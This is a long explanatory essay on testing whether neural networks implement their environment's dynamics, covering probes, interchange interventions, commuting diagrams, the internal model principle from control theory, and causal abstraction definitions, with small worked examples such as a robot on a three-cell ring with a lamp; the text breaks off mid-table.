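# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as a test of whether a neural network implements the dynamics of its environment

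## What it means to say that a network implements an environment's dynamics

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Artificial intelligence researchers use it mainly in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. There, the detailed model is a network with all its activations (the numbers its units take on as it runs), and the simple model is an algorithm that a person can follow. To test whether the two match, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace some activations with those from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the simple model predicts.

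Researchers often say that networks that play board games, plan routes or predict orbits have a "world model", which can mean at least three things. The first is that the network predicts its environment well. The second is that a person can decode the environment's state from the network's activations, usually with a probe, a small function fitted to read one quantity off them. The third is that the network's internal steps mirror the environment's steps. Only the third means that the network implements the environment's dynamics, and much of the published evidence concerns the first two.

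### A ring and a lamp

A robot stands on a ring of three cells, at position p in {0,1,2}. A lamp is either off (l = 0) or on (l = 1). The robot has two actions. "Move" takes it from p to p+1 mod 3. "Toggle" flips the lamp if the robot is in cell 0 and otherwise does nothing. An observer sees only the lamp.

The pair s = (p, l) is the environment's state, meaning what it carries from one time step to the next. Its transition map f gives the next state from the present state and the input, which here is the action:

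- f((p, l), move) = (p+1 mod 3, l)
- f((p, l), toggle) = (0, 1−l) if p = 0, and (p, l) otherwise

Position affects the lamp only through toggles, but that is enough to tell all six states apart. Read the lamp, then toggle, move and toggle again, reading it after each action:

| State (p, l) | Now | After toggle | After move | After second toggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
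| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No two rows agree, and in this sense p is part of the state even though nobody observes it. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment's states as classes of histories that give the same predictions for every future course of action. By that definition, the ring with its lamp has exactly six states.

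### What good prediction leaves open

If a network learns to predict the next lamp reading, a high score is weak evidence that it tracks the robot's position. When a coin toss picks each action, half the steps are moves and only a third of the toggles happen in cell 0, so a rule that repeats the last reading is right five times in six. When the lamp is off, cells 1 and 2 also give the same next reading whichever action comes next. Their readings first differ after two actions, a move and then a toggle.

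*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of a model that outputs legal moves without tracking the board. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. When each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that picks a column at random outputs a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Planetary orbits are a harder case because the predictions are good. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that predicted planets' future positions accurately. When the researchers trained it further to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained transformers on simulated orbits and varied how many past positions each one received. With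 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 (R² is the share of a quantity's variation that the probe accounts for). With two positions, the probes recovered the ellipse less well and instead recovered the gravitational force, with an R² of about 0.999.

Two successive positions are enough to determine a planet's place and velocity, so a network given only those has to compute the next state from the current one, as in Newton's mechanics. A network given 100 positions can instead fit a curve and extend it, which earns it the label "Kepler" rather than "Newton". The curve-fitting networks made better long-range predictions, so ranking the networks by accuracy would put the ones that resemble Newton's mechanics last. However, both labels are based on probes, which show what a person can read from the activations but don't establish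 what the network uses in its computation.

Even perfect prediction would not show that a network implements its environment's dynamics. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, but that calling the table a model of the game seems unhelpful.

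### The square

Take a network that carries a list of activations h from step to step, receives one action at each step and outputs a prediction of the lamp. Write g for its transition map, so that g(h, a) is the network's state after action a. To compare it with the environment we need one more function, the state map τ, which translates network states into environment states. The network's steps mirror the environment's steps if, for every state h that the network can reach and every action a,

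τ(g(h, a)) = f(τ(h), a).

```
               g( · , a)
        h  ───────────────►  g(h, a)
        │                       │
      τ │                       │ τ
        ▼                       ▼
      τ(h) ───────────────►  f(τ(h), a)
               f( · , a)
```

Going right and then down steps the network and translates the result, while going down and then right translates first and then steps the environment. A diagram commutes when every route between the same two corners gives the same result. A map τ that makes this diagram commute is called a homomorphism. It carries the steps of one system over into steps of the other, much as a logarithm carries multiplication over into addition. If the equation holds for single steps, it also holds for any number of steps, because the squares can be joined one after another.

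A hand-built network of five units illustrates the check. Three position units (x0, x1, x2) hold a single 1 and two 0s. Unit y stores the lamp's state and is the output. Unit c alternates between 0 and 1 at every step and affects no other unit. On "move", the 1 passes to the next position unit, and from x2 back to x0. On "toggle", y flips if x0 = 1. The map τ gets p from which position unit holds the 1, gets l from y, and ignores c.

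Let h = (1,0,0; 0; 0), where the entries are the position units, y and c, in that order. Then τ(h) = (0, 0), which means the robot is in cell 0 and the lamp is off.

- Move. The network goes to (0,1,0; 0; 1), which τ translates as (1, 0). In the environment, f((0, 0), move) = (1, 0).
- Toggle. The network goes to (1,0,0; 1; 1), which τ translates as (0, 1). In the environment, f((0, 0), toggle) = (0, 1).

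Both routes give the same result, and the same rules show that they also agree for the remaining states. The network has twelve states, two for each state of the environment, so τ discards some information about the network while preserving the match.

The equation appears in several fields. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly more general form of it to define a map between systems. The internal model principle is a family of control-theory results according to which a controller that cancels a class of disturbances must reproduce the dynamics that generate them. In reinforcement learning, van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, trained networks to satisfy a similar equation, but with the map running from the environment's states to the network's. They had to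 guard against a trivial solution in which the network sends every state to the same point, so that the equation holds whatever the environment does. Here τ runs from network to environment, and a constant τ fails on the ring because "move" always changes p.

A map that reports the lamp the wrong way round also makes the square commute, since exchanging on and off everywhere leaves the rules in f unchanged. To exclude it, we must also require the network's lamp output to equal the l in τ(h). A network that only stored the list of past actions would pass too, with a τ that replays the list through f. In that case τ, not the network, would be computing the environment's state, so the claim that the network implements the environment would mean very little. Li and colleagues' definition, which covers states but not the effects of actions, avoids this by requiring the map from activations to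 come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, such as linear ones.

### Why a probe cannot establish it

A probe resembles τ, and it could serve as τ if it returned the correct environment state after every possible sequence of actions. When an action a takes the network from h to g(h, a), it takes the environment from τ(h) to f(τ(h), a), so a probe that is correct both times satisfies the equation on every network state reached in a run. Real probing experiments show much less, because they report average accuracy over sampled inputs, which may hide the errors that matter for the next step.

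Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. But if the square commuted, two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, would leave the network with the same legal continuations. The three networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 on a measure of this, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, the share of valid routes from one network fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%.

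Many networks also have one part that encodes new observations and another that predicts future states, and probing the encoder doesn't test the predictor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this using a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. They kept a perfect encoding of the state and added noise to the transitions. The state could still be decoded with an R² of 1, but multi-step predictions got worse and the controller earned less reward. They then tested TD-MPC2, an agent that learns a transition map along with estimates of reward and a policy. When it was trained from images on the cart and on a pendulum, its multi-step predictions were almost unrelated to the states its own encoder later produced. Performance dropped sharply when they removed the reward, value and policy components and planned with the transition map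 alone, because those components had been compensating for inaccurate dynamics.

A successful probe also doesn't show that training produced the structure it reads. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden variables through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both variables as well as it did from a trained network. The inputs alone may also be enough to determine the state. On the ring, anyone who knows where the robot started can find p by counting moves, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute p from the raw list of actions.

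Finally, a network's activations can contain information that the network does not use. Li and colleagues describe a network in which one part of the activations holds the state of the world and the output depends only on the other part. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) reports a similar case in a network trained to predict the next state of a pendulum. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the activations with an R² of 1.00. But when Liao and Cao overwrote the energy reading in the activations with its value from another state, the prediction did not change to match (the correlation was −0.01). A new readout from the same activations, trained to give the height of the swing, did change to match (0.97). The network can predict the next state without using energy because angle and speed suffice. Liao and Cao also concede that overwriting one direction misses any other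 copies of the energy, so their test can understate how much a network relies on it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the answer in a network that counts objects in images. Activations in the middle layers affected the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. Probes could read the count accurately from some activations in the final layer, but those activations had no effect on the answer.

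### From reading activations to changing them

Overwriting an activation is a different kind of experiment from reading it, and can be described in terms of causal models and interventions. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of the one its function would compute, while the other variables are still computed by their own functions. These are essentially the definitions in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), which aims to establish when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network.

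The ring becomes a causal model if we give position and lamp a separate variable at each time step. If the robot starts in state (0, 0), moves, and then toggles, it is in cell 1 when it toggles, so the lamp stays off. If we intervene after the move and set the position to 0, the toggle turns the lamp on. The five-unit network is also a causal model, with a variable for each unit at each time step. Setting its position units to (1, 0, 0) at the same moment makes y flip, so the two models agree under this intervention.

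We could easily find the right units because we built the network. In a trained network, someone has to propose τ, and the table of lamp readings narrows the choice. If the square commutes and the lamp output is right, then the network started from h gives the same readings as the environment started from τ(h), whatever the actions. No two of the six states share all their readings, so only one of them can be τ(h). But this argument applies to h as a whole, so it doesn't show which activations to change to alter p without altering l. It also covers only states that the network reaches by itself, and replacing some activations can produce a combination that no ordinary run contains. This raises the questions of whether activation swaps test this square and whether they determine τ.

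## The commuting diagram in the internal model principle

Control theorists derived a square of this kind in the 1970s from a controller's ability to hold some quantity exactly on target despite disturbances, rather than from what the controller contains. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) traces the internal model principle to B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham, who proved it for linear systems.

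A car with cruise control is climbing a long, even hill. If the controller adds throttle in proportion to the speed error, the car settles slightly below the set speed, because zero error would mean no extra throttle. An integrator solves this by adding up past errors and holding the total when the error reaches zero, so the extra throttle continues. The controller contains a model of the hill in the limited sense that an integrator with zero input produces a constant output, and the hill's slope is also constant.

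### The linear case

In the standard set-up, a controller acts on a "plant" (here the car) while an environment disturbs it. The environment's state is a list of numbers w, which changes at the rate w′ = Sw, where S is a fixed matrix. The controller has a state x of its own and receives an error signal e, which is zero when the plant is on target:

x′ = Gx + Be.

If the loop is stable, x converges to Tw, where w is the environment's state and T is a constant matrix. *Data-Driven Output Regulation via Internal Model Principle* (Lin and Huang, 2024) shows that this happens because the differences between the actual and settled values follow the equations of the undisturbed loop, whose solutions decay to zero.

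Once the error is zero, the controller runs by itself, so x′ = Gx = GTw. But x = Tw also gives x′ = Tw′ = TSw. Both equations hold for every w, and therefore

TS = GT.

This is the commuting square in matrix form, except that T maps environment states to controller states, whereas τ maps network states to environment states.

For a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω, let w1′ = w2 and w2′ = −ω²w1. The eigenvalues of S (the numbers λ for which Sv = λv for some non-zero vector v) are then iω and −iω. Such a pair means that a system can oscillate at frequency ω without growing or dying out. Take an eigenvector v with Sv = iωv and apply the square:

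G(Tv) = T(Sv) = iω(Tv).

If T is one-to-one, Tv is not zero, so iω is an eigenvalue of G as well. The same argument works for −iω. The controller must therefore contain an oscillator with the same frequency as the disturbance.

A small loop makes this concrete. The plant has one variable y, which should stay at zero, and the controller sends it a signal u:

- Plant: y′ = −y + u + w1
- Controller: x1′ = x2 + y, x2′ = −ω²x1, u = −x1

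When y = 0, the controller and the environment have the same equations. If x1 = w1 and x2 = w2 as well, then u cancels the disturbance and y stays at zero. The loop converges to this condition from any start, because the quantity y² + (x1−w1)² + (x2−w2)²/ω² falls at the rate 2y². It can stop falling only if y stays at zero, which requires x1 = w1 and x2 = w2. Here T is the identity matrix and G equals S.

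If the disturbance has frequency 1 but the controller is tuned to 1.1, the error never dies out. It settles into an oscillation with about 17% of the disturbance's amplitude, compared with 71% without a controller. The only solution of TS = GT is then T = 0, which would hold the controller's state at zero, where it cannot cancel the disturbance.

### Why robustness enters

The argument about eigenvalues needs T to be one-to-one, which the commuting square does not guarantee. If Tw = 0, then TSw = GTw = 0, so S maps any state that T sends to zero to a state that T also sends to zero. For a single sinusoid, the environment's state is two-dimensional and S maps no line to itself, so T is either one-to-one or zero everywhere. In a richer environment, T can be zero on some components and not others. *Output regulation and internal model principle*, a chapter of lecture notes on control, sets the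 task of following a sinusoid while cancelling an unknown constant force. Its environment has the eigenvalues 0, iω and −iω. If the constant force never reaches the plant, T can send the component with eigenvalue 0 to zero and still be one-to-one on the sinusoid.

The controller can do without a model of the sinusoid too. The plant in those notes is a second-order system, and for some values of its coefficients it oscillates freely at exactly ω. A controller that only damps the error and has no state of its own then makes the plant follow the sinusoid perfectly, because the plant itself contains the oscillator. However, the slightest change in the plant's natural frequency would make the tracking imperfect.

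Francis and Wonham excluded such lucky matches by requiring that regulation survive small changes to the plant. This is stronger than requiring T to be one-to-one. For a plant with p regulated outputs, Lin and Huang define the internal model as p copies of a block with the same eigenvalues as S, whereas the square alone requires only one copy. *Robust Controllers for Regular Linear Systems with Infinite-Dimensional Exosystems* (2016) states the requirement in terms of eigenvectors. For each frequency in the environment, the controller needs at least as many independent eigenvectors as the plant has outputs.

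Some extra condition is needed because, as Sontag points out in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, a system that always outputs zero regulates perfectly but contains no model of anything. Sontag replaces robustness with the condition that the output must react to sudden changes in the input, which suits biology better. One example is a model of how the bacterium *E. coli* adapts to a constant level of a chemical. Its two variables are the concentrations of bound and unbound receptors, and neither equation looks like an integrator. But the rate of change of the summed concentrations equals the output, so the sum is an integrator. This sum is the internal model, and seeing it requires a change of coordinates.

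### The same argument without matrices

*Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) moved the result from linear equations to abstract automata, and Wonham's later work with J. S. A. Hepburn extended it to smooth nonlinear systems. Baltieri and colleagues restate this version using only sets and functions, which makes it easier to see what each assumption is needed for.

They call a system M a model of a system X if there is a map from X's states onto M's states that commutes with the transition maps. "Onto" means that every state of M corresponds to at least one state of X. If the systems receive inputs, a second map translates X's inputs into M's, and the translation may depend on X's state. M can be much coarser than X, since many states of X may map to one state of M.

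The ring of three cells can serve as an environment if its robot moves on at every step and does nothing else. Let w be its cell. The robot disturbs a plant whenever it is in cell 0, and a controller with a state x in {0,1,2} tries to cancel the disturbance. Write d(w) = 1 if w = 0 and d(w) = 0 otherwise, and let the controller's signal be u(x) = 1 if x = 0 and u(x) = 0 otherwise. At each step:

- Environment: w becomes w+1 mod 3.
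- Plant: y becomes d(w) − u(x). The target is y = 0.
- Controller: if y = 1, x becomes 2. Otherwise x becomes x+1 mod 3.

The controller's rule works because y = 1 means the robot was in cell 0 one step ago and will be in cell 2 one step from now. From any starting state, the system reaches a state with x = w and y = 0 within five steps, and both equalities hold from then on.

The principle assumes that the system divides into an environment that receives no inputs, a plant that receives the states of the other two, and a controller that receives only the plant's state. Three further assumptions concern the behaviour of the whole system.

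**Regulation** means that the whole system enters the same set of states from every starting state, never leaves that set, and meets the target in every state of it. On the ring, this set consists of the three states (w, y, x) = (0,0,0), (1,0,1) and (2,0,2).

**Autonomy** means that, on that set, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. The controller uses feedback to reach the target and runs without it afterwards. Here x goes to x+1.

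**Uniqueness** means that, on that set, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole. For example, if the robot is in cell 1, then y = 0 and x = 1.

The first theorem assumes only regulation and autonomy. It states that, on the regulated states, the controller is a model of the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. The map takes (w, y, x) to x. The square commutes if stepping the whole system and then reading off x gives the same result as reading off x and then stepping the controller by itself. Autonomy guarantees this, because the next x does not depend on w or y. Regulation ensures that the system never leaves the regulated states, so the argument applies again at the next step.

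If we add uniqueness, we get Hepburn and Wonham's theorem that the controller is a model of the environment on the regulated states. Uniqueness lets us go from a cell w to the one state of the whole system that contains it, and from there to x. Both stages commute with time, so the combined map T does too.

```
             environment
        w  ───────────────►  w+1
        │                     │
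      T │                     │ T
        ▼                     ▼
        x  ───────────────►  x+1
          controller, y = 0
```

The lower arrow describes the controller only while y = 0. In the state w = 1, y = 1, x = 0, for example, the controller jumps to 2 instead of moving to 1. The theorem therefore does not describe how the controller behaves while it is correcting an error. A controller could mirror its environment perfectly at the target and follow any rule elsewhere that brings it back.

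### How strong the assumptions are

Baltieri and colleagues regard uniqueness as the core of the Hepburn–Wonham result but find it hard to motivate in practice. They consider the first theorem stronger because it does not require uniqueness.

An idle component is enough to break uniqueness. If the ring's controller has an extra unit that alternates between 0 and 1 and affects nothing else, like unit c in the five-unit network, the unit may start at either value, so each cell occurs with two states of the whole system. Regulation is as good as before, and the enlarged controller still models the whole system. But no map takes the robot's cell to the controller's state, because the cell does not determine the extra unit's value. We could make the square commute again by ignoring the unit, but then the model is only a part of the controller that we chose, and the theorem does not determine which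 part to choose.

In the linear case, stability makes the settled state unique for each environment state w, because the system converges to x = Tw from every starting state. In the nonlinear case, Bin and colleagues describe the settled states as the graph of a map that may assign several values to one environment state, and they derive their equations for the case where it assigns only one.

Autonomy is also a strong assumption. Baltieri and colleagues note that it fails for many ordinary control strategies, because when there is noise and the target allows a margin of error, the controller has to keep reacting to stay inside the margin. It also fails for a network that uses a new observation at every step, even if its predictions are accurate.

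*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) partly justifies autonomy by deriving it from robustness. It assumes that perfect regulation survives a family of changes to the environment and the plant, and that this family is rich enough that, for a fixed controller state, the states of the environment and plant can take all their possible values. The equation for perfect regulation gives the same next controller state in all these cases, so the next controller state can depend only on the present one. The argument is sound, but the richness condition is a large assumption, and Wonham calls it crucial.

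### Models with one state, and how to exclude them

Under the definition of a model given above, a system with a single state is a model of everything, which is the trivial solution that van der Pol and colleagues had to guard against. Baltieri and colleagues call a model trivial when the modelled system splits into two parts that do not influence each other and the model copies only one of them, and the one-state model is the extreme case of this.

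The theorems can yield a model with only one state. Suppose we remove the disturbance from the ring by setting d(w) = 0 everywhere, and replace the controller with one that has a single state and sends no signal. After one step, y is zero and stays zero. Regulation, autonomy and uniqueness all hold, so under the theorems this controller counts as a model of the robot's journey around the ring.

Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* uses a golf example to challenge the older "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby. If the ground around a hole slopes so that every putt goes in, the simplest good regulator keeps the putter at one fixed angle, and that angle contains no information about where the hole is.

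Wonham excludes these cases with an observability condition called detectability, which requires the full sequence of controller states to determine the state of the environment as long as regulation is perfect. A controller that stays in one state fails this condition unless the environment also has only one state.

T is one-to-one if detectability holds. Suppose T maps two environment states w and v to the same controller state. By autonomy, the controller then passes through the same sequence of states in both cases. By detectability, only one environment state can produce that sequence, so w = v. The controller must therefore have at least as many states as the regulated part of the environment, and it contains a faithful copy of the environment's dynamics.

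Wonham adds that one could drop detectability and replace the environment by its "observable factor", the part that can be inferred from the controller's states. Suppose the robot walks around six cells instead of three and disturbs the plant in cells 0 and 3. The controller for the three-cell ring still works unchanged. Cells 0 and 3 map to the same controller state, as do 1 and 4, and 2 and 5, so the controller's state doesn't show which half of the circuit the robot is in. The observable factor is therefore a ring of three cells.

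When T is one-to-one, its inverse maps controller states to environment states and commutes with time evolution, so it is a τ of the kind defined for the network. But this τ exists only for controller states that occur when regulation is perfect, and the environment takes no actions as inputs.

The proof is so short that the theorem can seem to assume its conclusion. *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that this is about right, but argues that Wonham and others add the claim that real controllers naturally satisfy the assumptions when they do their job. Applying the principle to a given system therefore requires checking those assumptions.

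Even with detectability, Thobani argues, the criteria admit systems that nobody would call models. A bicycle with front suspension rides over bumpy ground that gradually levels out. The environment's state is the height of the ground under the wheel and the next change in that height, and the controller is the spring. Each ground height determines one spring length, so the spring satisfies all the conditions. But it gets its information from the ground moment by moment, and no one could run it separately to predict what lies ahead. Regulation is perfect only once the ground is level. At that point the spring mirrors an environment that has stopped changing, which is weak even by the principle's own standard.

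Thobani's second example is meant to work even if we require that the environment not act on the controller during perfect regulation. Waves on a beach alternate between high and low. The first wave either throws a rock far up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and the rock stays there. The rock also emits radiation in a sequence that never repeats, so its physical state works as a clock. The rock's location records the first wave and the clock records the time, so together they determine the height of the current wave. If we group the rock's states by the wave they occur with, the map from waves to groups is one-to-one and commutes with time evolution.

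Here the match comes entirely from the grouping, since we need to know the waves to form the groups. The same was true of the network that stored only a list of past actions, where τ computed the environment's state. Thobani concludes that a model must also make predictions that some agent can use to guide its actions. This requirement concerns how the internal states affect behaviour, which is not part of the square but can be tested by intervening on those states.

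### A robot that acts

The controllers so far face an environment that runs by itself. In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) let the robot's commands change the environment, and they use the same equation as for the five-unit network. They replace successful regulation with the condition that the robot's coupling with its environment is "surpriseless", meaning that the robot's internal state always determines the current sensor reading, whatever commands led to that state.

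If commands can take the combined system from any state to any other, this condition is equivalent to the existence of a bisimulation. A bisimulation is a set of pairs, each with an environment state and an internal state. The starting states form a pair, every command takes each pair to a pair in the set, and the internal state in each pair gives the right sensor reading. One internal state may belong to several pairs, so a bisimulation can be much weaker than a copy of the environment. If the sensor always shows the same reading, a robot with one internal state satisfies the condition, as the idle controller did.

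To get an exact copy of the environment, Weinstein and colleagues start with a robot that remembers its entire history of commands and then merge histories. A grouping of histories is "sufficient" if two histories in the same group always stay together when the same command is added to both. They use the coarsest sufficient grouping that never merges histories with different current sensor readings. If commands can take the environment from any state to any other, and the sensor can eventually distinguish any two states, then the groups and their transitions are isomorphic to the environment. In other words, a one-to-one correspondence between groups and environment states commutes with every command.

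The ring with the lamp meets both requirements. The earlier table shows that lamp readings distinguish all six states, and some series of moves and toggles leads from any state to any other. Suppose the robot starts in cell 0 with the lamp off. A history of three moves is in the same group as the empty history, because three moves bring the robot back to where it started. "Move, toggle" is in the same group as "move", because toggling in cell 1 does nothing. Merging histories this way leaves exactly six groups.

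Weinstein and colleagues describe an arm whose three joints turn in one-degree steps among obstacles, with a sensor that clicks in only one position. Even with so little sensing, the coarsest sufficient grouping of the arm's command histories is isomorphic to its full set of reachable positions.

The proof uses an infinite tree of histories and doesn't give a practical way to compute the grouping. Weinstein and colleagues concede that sufficiency is an unrealistic assumption and that most applications don't need an exact copy. They propose looking for groupings that keep only what matters for a task. A trained network would presumably fall into this weaker category, which their theorem doesn't cover.

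### Reading the map backwards as belief

Baltieri and colleagues connect the principle to Bayesian filtering, in which an observer updates beliefs about a changing hidden state as observations arrive. A map from the environment onto the controller assigns to each controller state the set of environment states that map to it. We can treat this set as a belief about where the environment might be, a list of possibilities without probabilities. On the six-cell ring, controller state 1 corresponds to the belief "cell 1 or cell 4". One step later, the controller is in state 2, which corresponds to "cell 2 or cell 5", so the belief stays correct as the environment moves.

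Baltieri and colleagues show that every model of an autonomous system gives rise to such an interpretation, but a very simple one. The beliefs never overlap, and observations never change them, because a controller on target runs without input. Filtering in general allows beliefs to overlap and observations to change them, so they regard filtering as the broader notion of a model.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) allows the agent to keep receiving input. It proves that an agent regulates an environment successfully exactly when we can interpret it as having beliefs about that environment and updating them in a roughly Bayesian way. We don't have to interpret the agent this way, and a simpler model may make better sense of it. The environment in the model also doesn't have to be the true one. An agent that would succeed in several environments has an interpretation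 for each of them, so we could interpret the controller that works on both rings as having a model of three cells or of six.

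## Exact, constructive and approximate causal abstraction

The internal model principle compares two systems as they run, while causal abstraction also compares how they behave after an intervention. This added comparison requires a second map, from interventions on the detailed model to interventions on the simple one.

In one example from medicine, no such map exists. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tried to change it through diet. Some experiments found that higher cholesterol raised the risk, and others found that it lowered it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) traces the conflict to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through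 HDL. Raising total cholesterol is therefore not a single intervention, and a model that contains only the total can't predict the result.

### Exact transformations

Call the low-level model L and the high-level model H. In the running example, L is the five-unit network and H is the ring with its lamp, both written as causal models. Solve(L) stands for the values that all of L's variables take when it runs, and L_I for the model L under an intervention I. The map τ now translates the values at every time step, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every permitted intervention I,

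τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I)).

```
                      ω
          I  ───────────────►  ω(I)
          │                      │
    run L │                      │ run H
          ▼                      ▼
     Solve(L_I)  ──────────►  Solve(H_ω(I))
                      τ
```

Geiger and colleagues use this form for models without randomness. Rubenstein and colleagues' original definition requires the translated results of L under I to have the same distribution as the results of H under ω(I).

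We already used an ω when we set the network's position units to (1, 0, 0) after a move and compared the result with setting the robot's position to 0. Some interventions on the network have no such counterpart. If the robot has just moved to cell 1 and we set only x0 to 1, the position units become (1, 1, 0). This marks two cells, so τ can't map it to a position. The definition therefore always specifies which interventions are permitted.

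Rubenstein and colleagues require that every high-level intervention have at least one low-level counterpart, and that ω preserve order, so that adding to a low-level intervention never undoes part of its high-level translation. Suppose two variables always cancel, so that their sum is zero without any intervention. If ω did not preserve order, it could translate "do nothing" as "set the sum to zero". The equation would hold, but the high-level model would contain an intervention that never took place.

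Suppose a model has n causes and m effects, and each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. If every cause has the same total weight a across the effects, then the average effect is a·n/m times the average cause, plus noise, and the model of the two averages is an exact transformation of the original model. LDL and HDL do not meet this condition because their effects differ. The result also requires every intervention to set all the causes, all the effects, or both. Setting only one cause does not fix the average, so it does not correspond to any intervention on the average.

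Rubenstein and colleagues also consider a linear system that settles down under a constant random input, and let τ map its entire history to the values at which it settles. They show that if the permitted interventions hold variables fixed for all time, a model of the settled values alone is an exact transformation of the system, even though it has no time steps. An exact transformation preserves only the effects of the permitted interventions, so a claim that a network implements an environment's dynamics needs a high-level model with a variable for each moment.

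### From exact to constructive

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that the definition of exact transformation is too permissive. If any two unrelated models have fixed background conditions and the only intervention allowed is to do nothing, each model has one possible outcome. A map τ that sends every state of the first model to the outcome of the second then satisfies the equation. A similar map works in the other direction, so each model is an exact transformation of the other. The controller with a single state satisfied the internal model principle in much the same way.

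Their first repair, which they call a uniform transformation, requires the equation to hold under all background conditions, but it still allows bad cases. In model A, X1 gets its value from outside and X2 copies X1. In model B, both variables get their values from outside, independently. We permit only interventions that set X1 in A, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in B. Let τ leave all values as they are, and let ω translate "set X1 to 1" in A as "set both to 1" in B. After either intervention both variables equal 1, so the transformation is exact. The reverse transformation is also exact, although X1 affects X2 only in A.

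This example depends on the choice of ω. Since τ maps each state to itself, "set X1 to 1" should translate to itself, and in B that would not change X2. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. To translate a low-level intervention, we list all low-level states compatible with it and apply τ to each. If this gives exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the translation sets those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no translation.

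At a single time step of the five-unit network, fixing the position units at (1, 0, 0) leaves y and c free. τ maps the compatible network states to (0, 0) and (0, 1), the two environment states with p = 0, so the intervention translates to "set p to 0". Fixing c leaves all six environment states possible, so it translates to "do nothing".

With ω fixed in this way, H is a τ-abstraction of L if the equation holds under all background conditions and τ maps onto every state of H. The last requirement rules out high-level states that correspond to nothing in the low-level model.

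A τ-abstraction may permit only a few interventions. In a strong abstraction, however, every intervention on H must have a low-level counterpart, and the equation must hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation. Beckers and Halpern give two sensible abstractions that are not strong. One describes an object by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its velocity, height and mass. If we set only the mass, any pair of energies is still possible with a suitable velocity and height, so the derived ω translates the intervention as "do nothing". But doubling the mass of an object without changing its velocity or height doubles both energies. The abstraction works only if we always set all three quantities together.

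The other example is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white. The high-level variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so if the upper half is all black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels. We therefore can't set one count to 5,000 and leave the other free to take any value, and can only set the two counts together.

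Constructive abstraction rules out such overlaps. It is a strong abstraction in which the low-level variables divide into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, with a possible remainder that τ does not depend on. Each high-level variable depends only on its own group. The five-unit network has this form at every time step, with c as the remainder.

Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice. They also conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, given a few minor technical conditions. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) proves the conjecture for the case where both models and τ are linear and effects along different paths do not cancel out.

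For nonlinear models, such as neural networks, the conjecture looks doubtful. John Wentworth's forum post *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* proposes a counterexample in which a model stores its variables in scrambled order and records the order in a further variable. τ has to read that further variable to compute every high-level variable, so the groups overlap. Wentworth was fairly confident in this example but had not ruled out another τ that would give separate groups. It replaced an earlier example, the flow of a fluid as an abstraction of colliding particles, which Wentworth withdrew because it is not even a τ-abstraction. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives more examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. A network that keeps the robot's position in different units at different times would resemble Wentworth's scrambled model, and looking for one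 fixed group of units would miss it.

### Quantities spread over several neurons

Hand-built networks can keep each concept in a separate group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues point out that in trained networks, researchers usually expect a concept to be spread over many neurons, each of which also carries parts of other concepts. An ordinary intervention on those neurons therefore cannot change one concept alone.

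Their example is a small model that computes whether two inputs, X1 and X2, are both 1. Between input and output it has two neurons, Y1 and Y2, which hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

| Inputs (X1, X2) | Neurons (Y1, Y2) |
|---|---|
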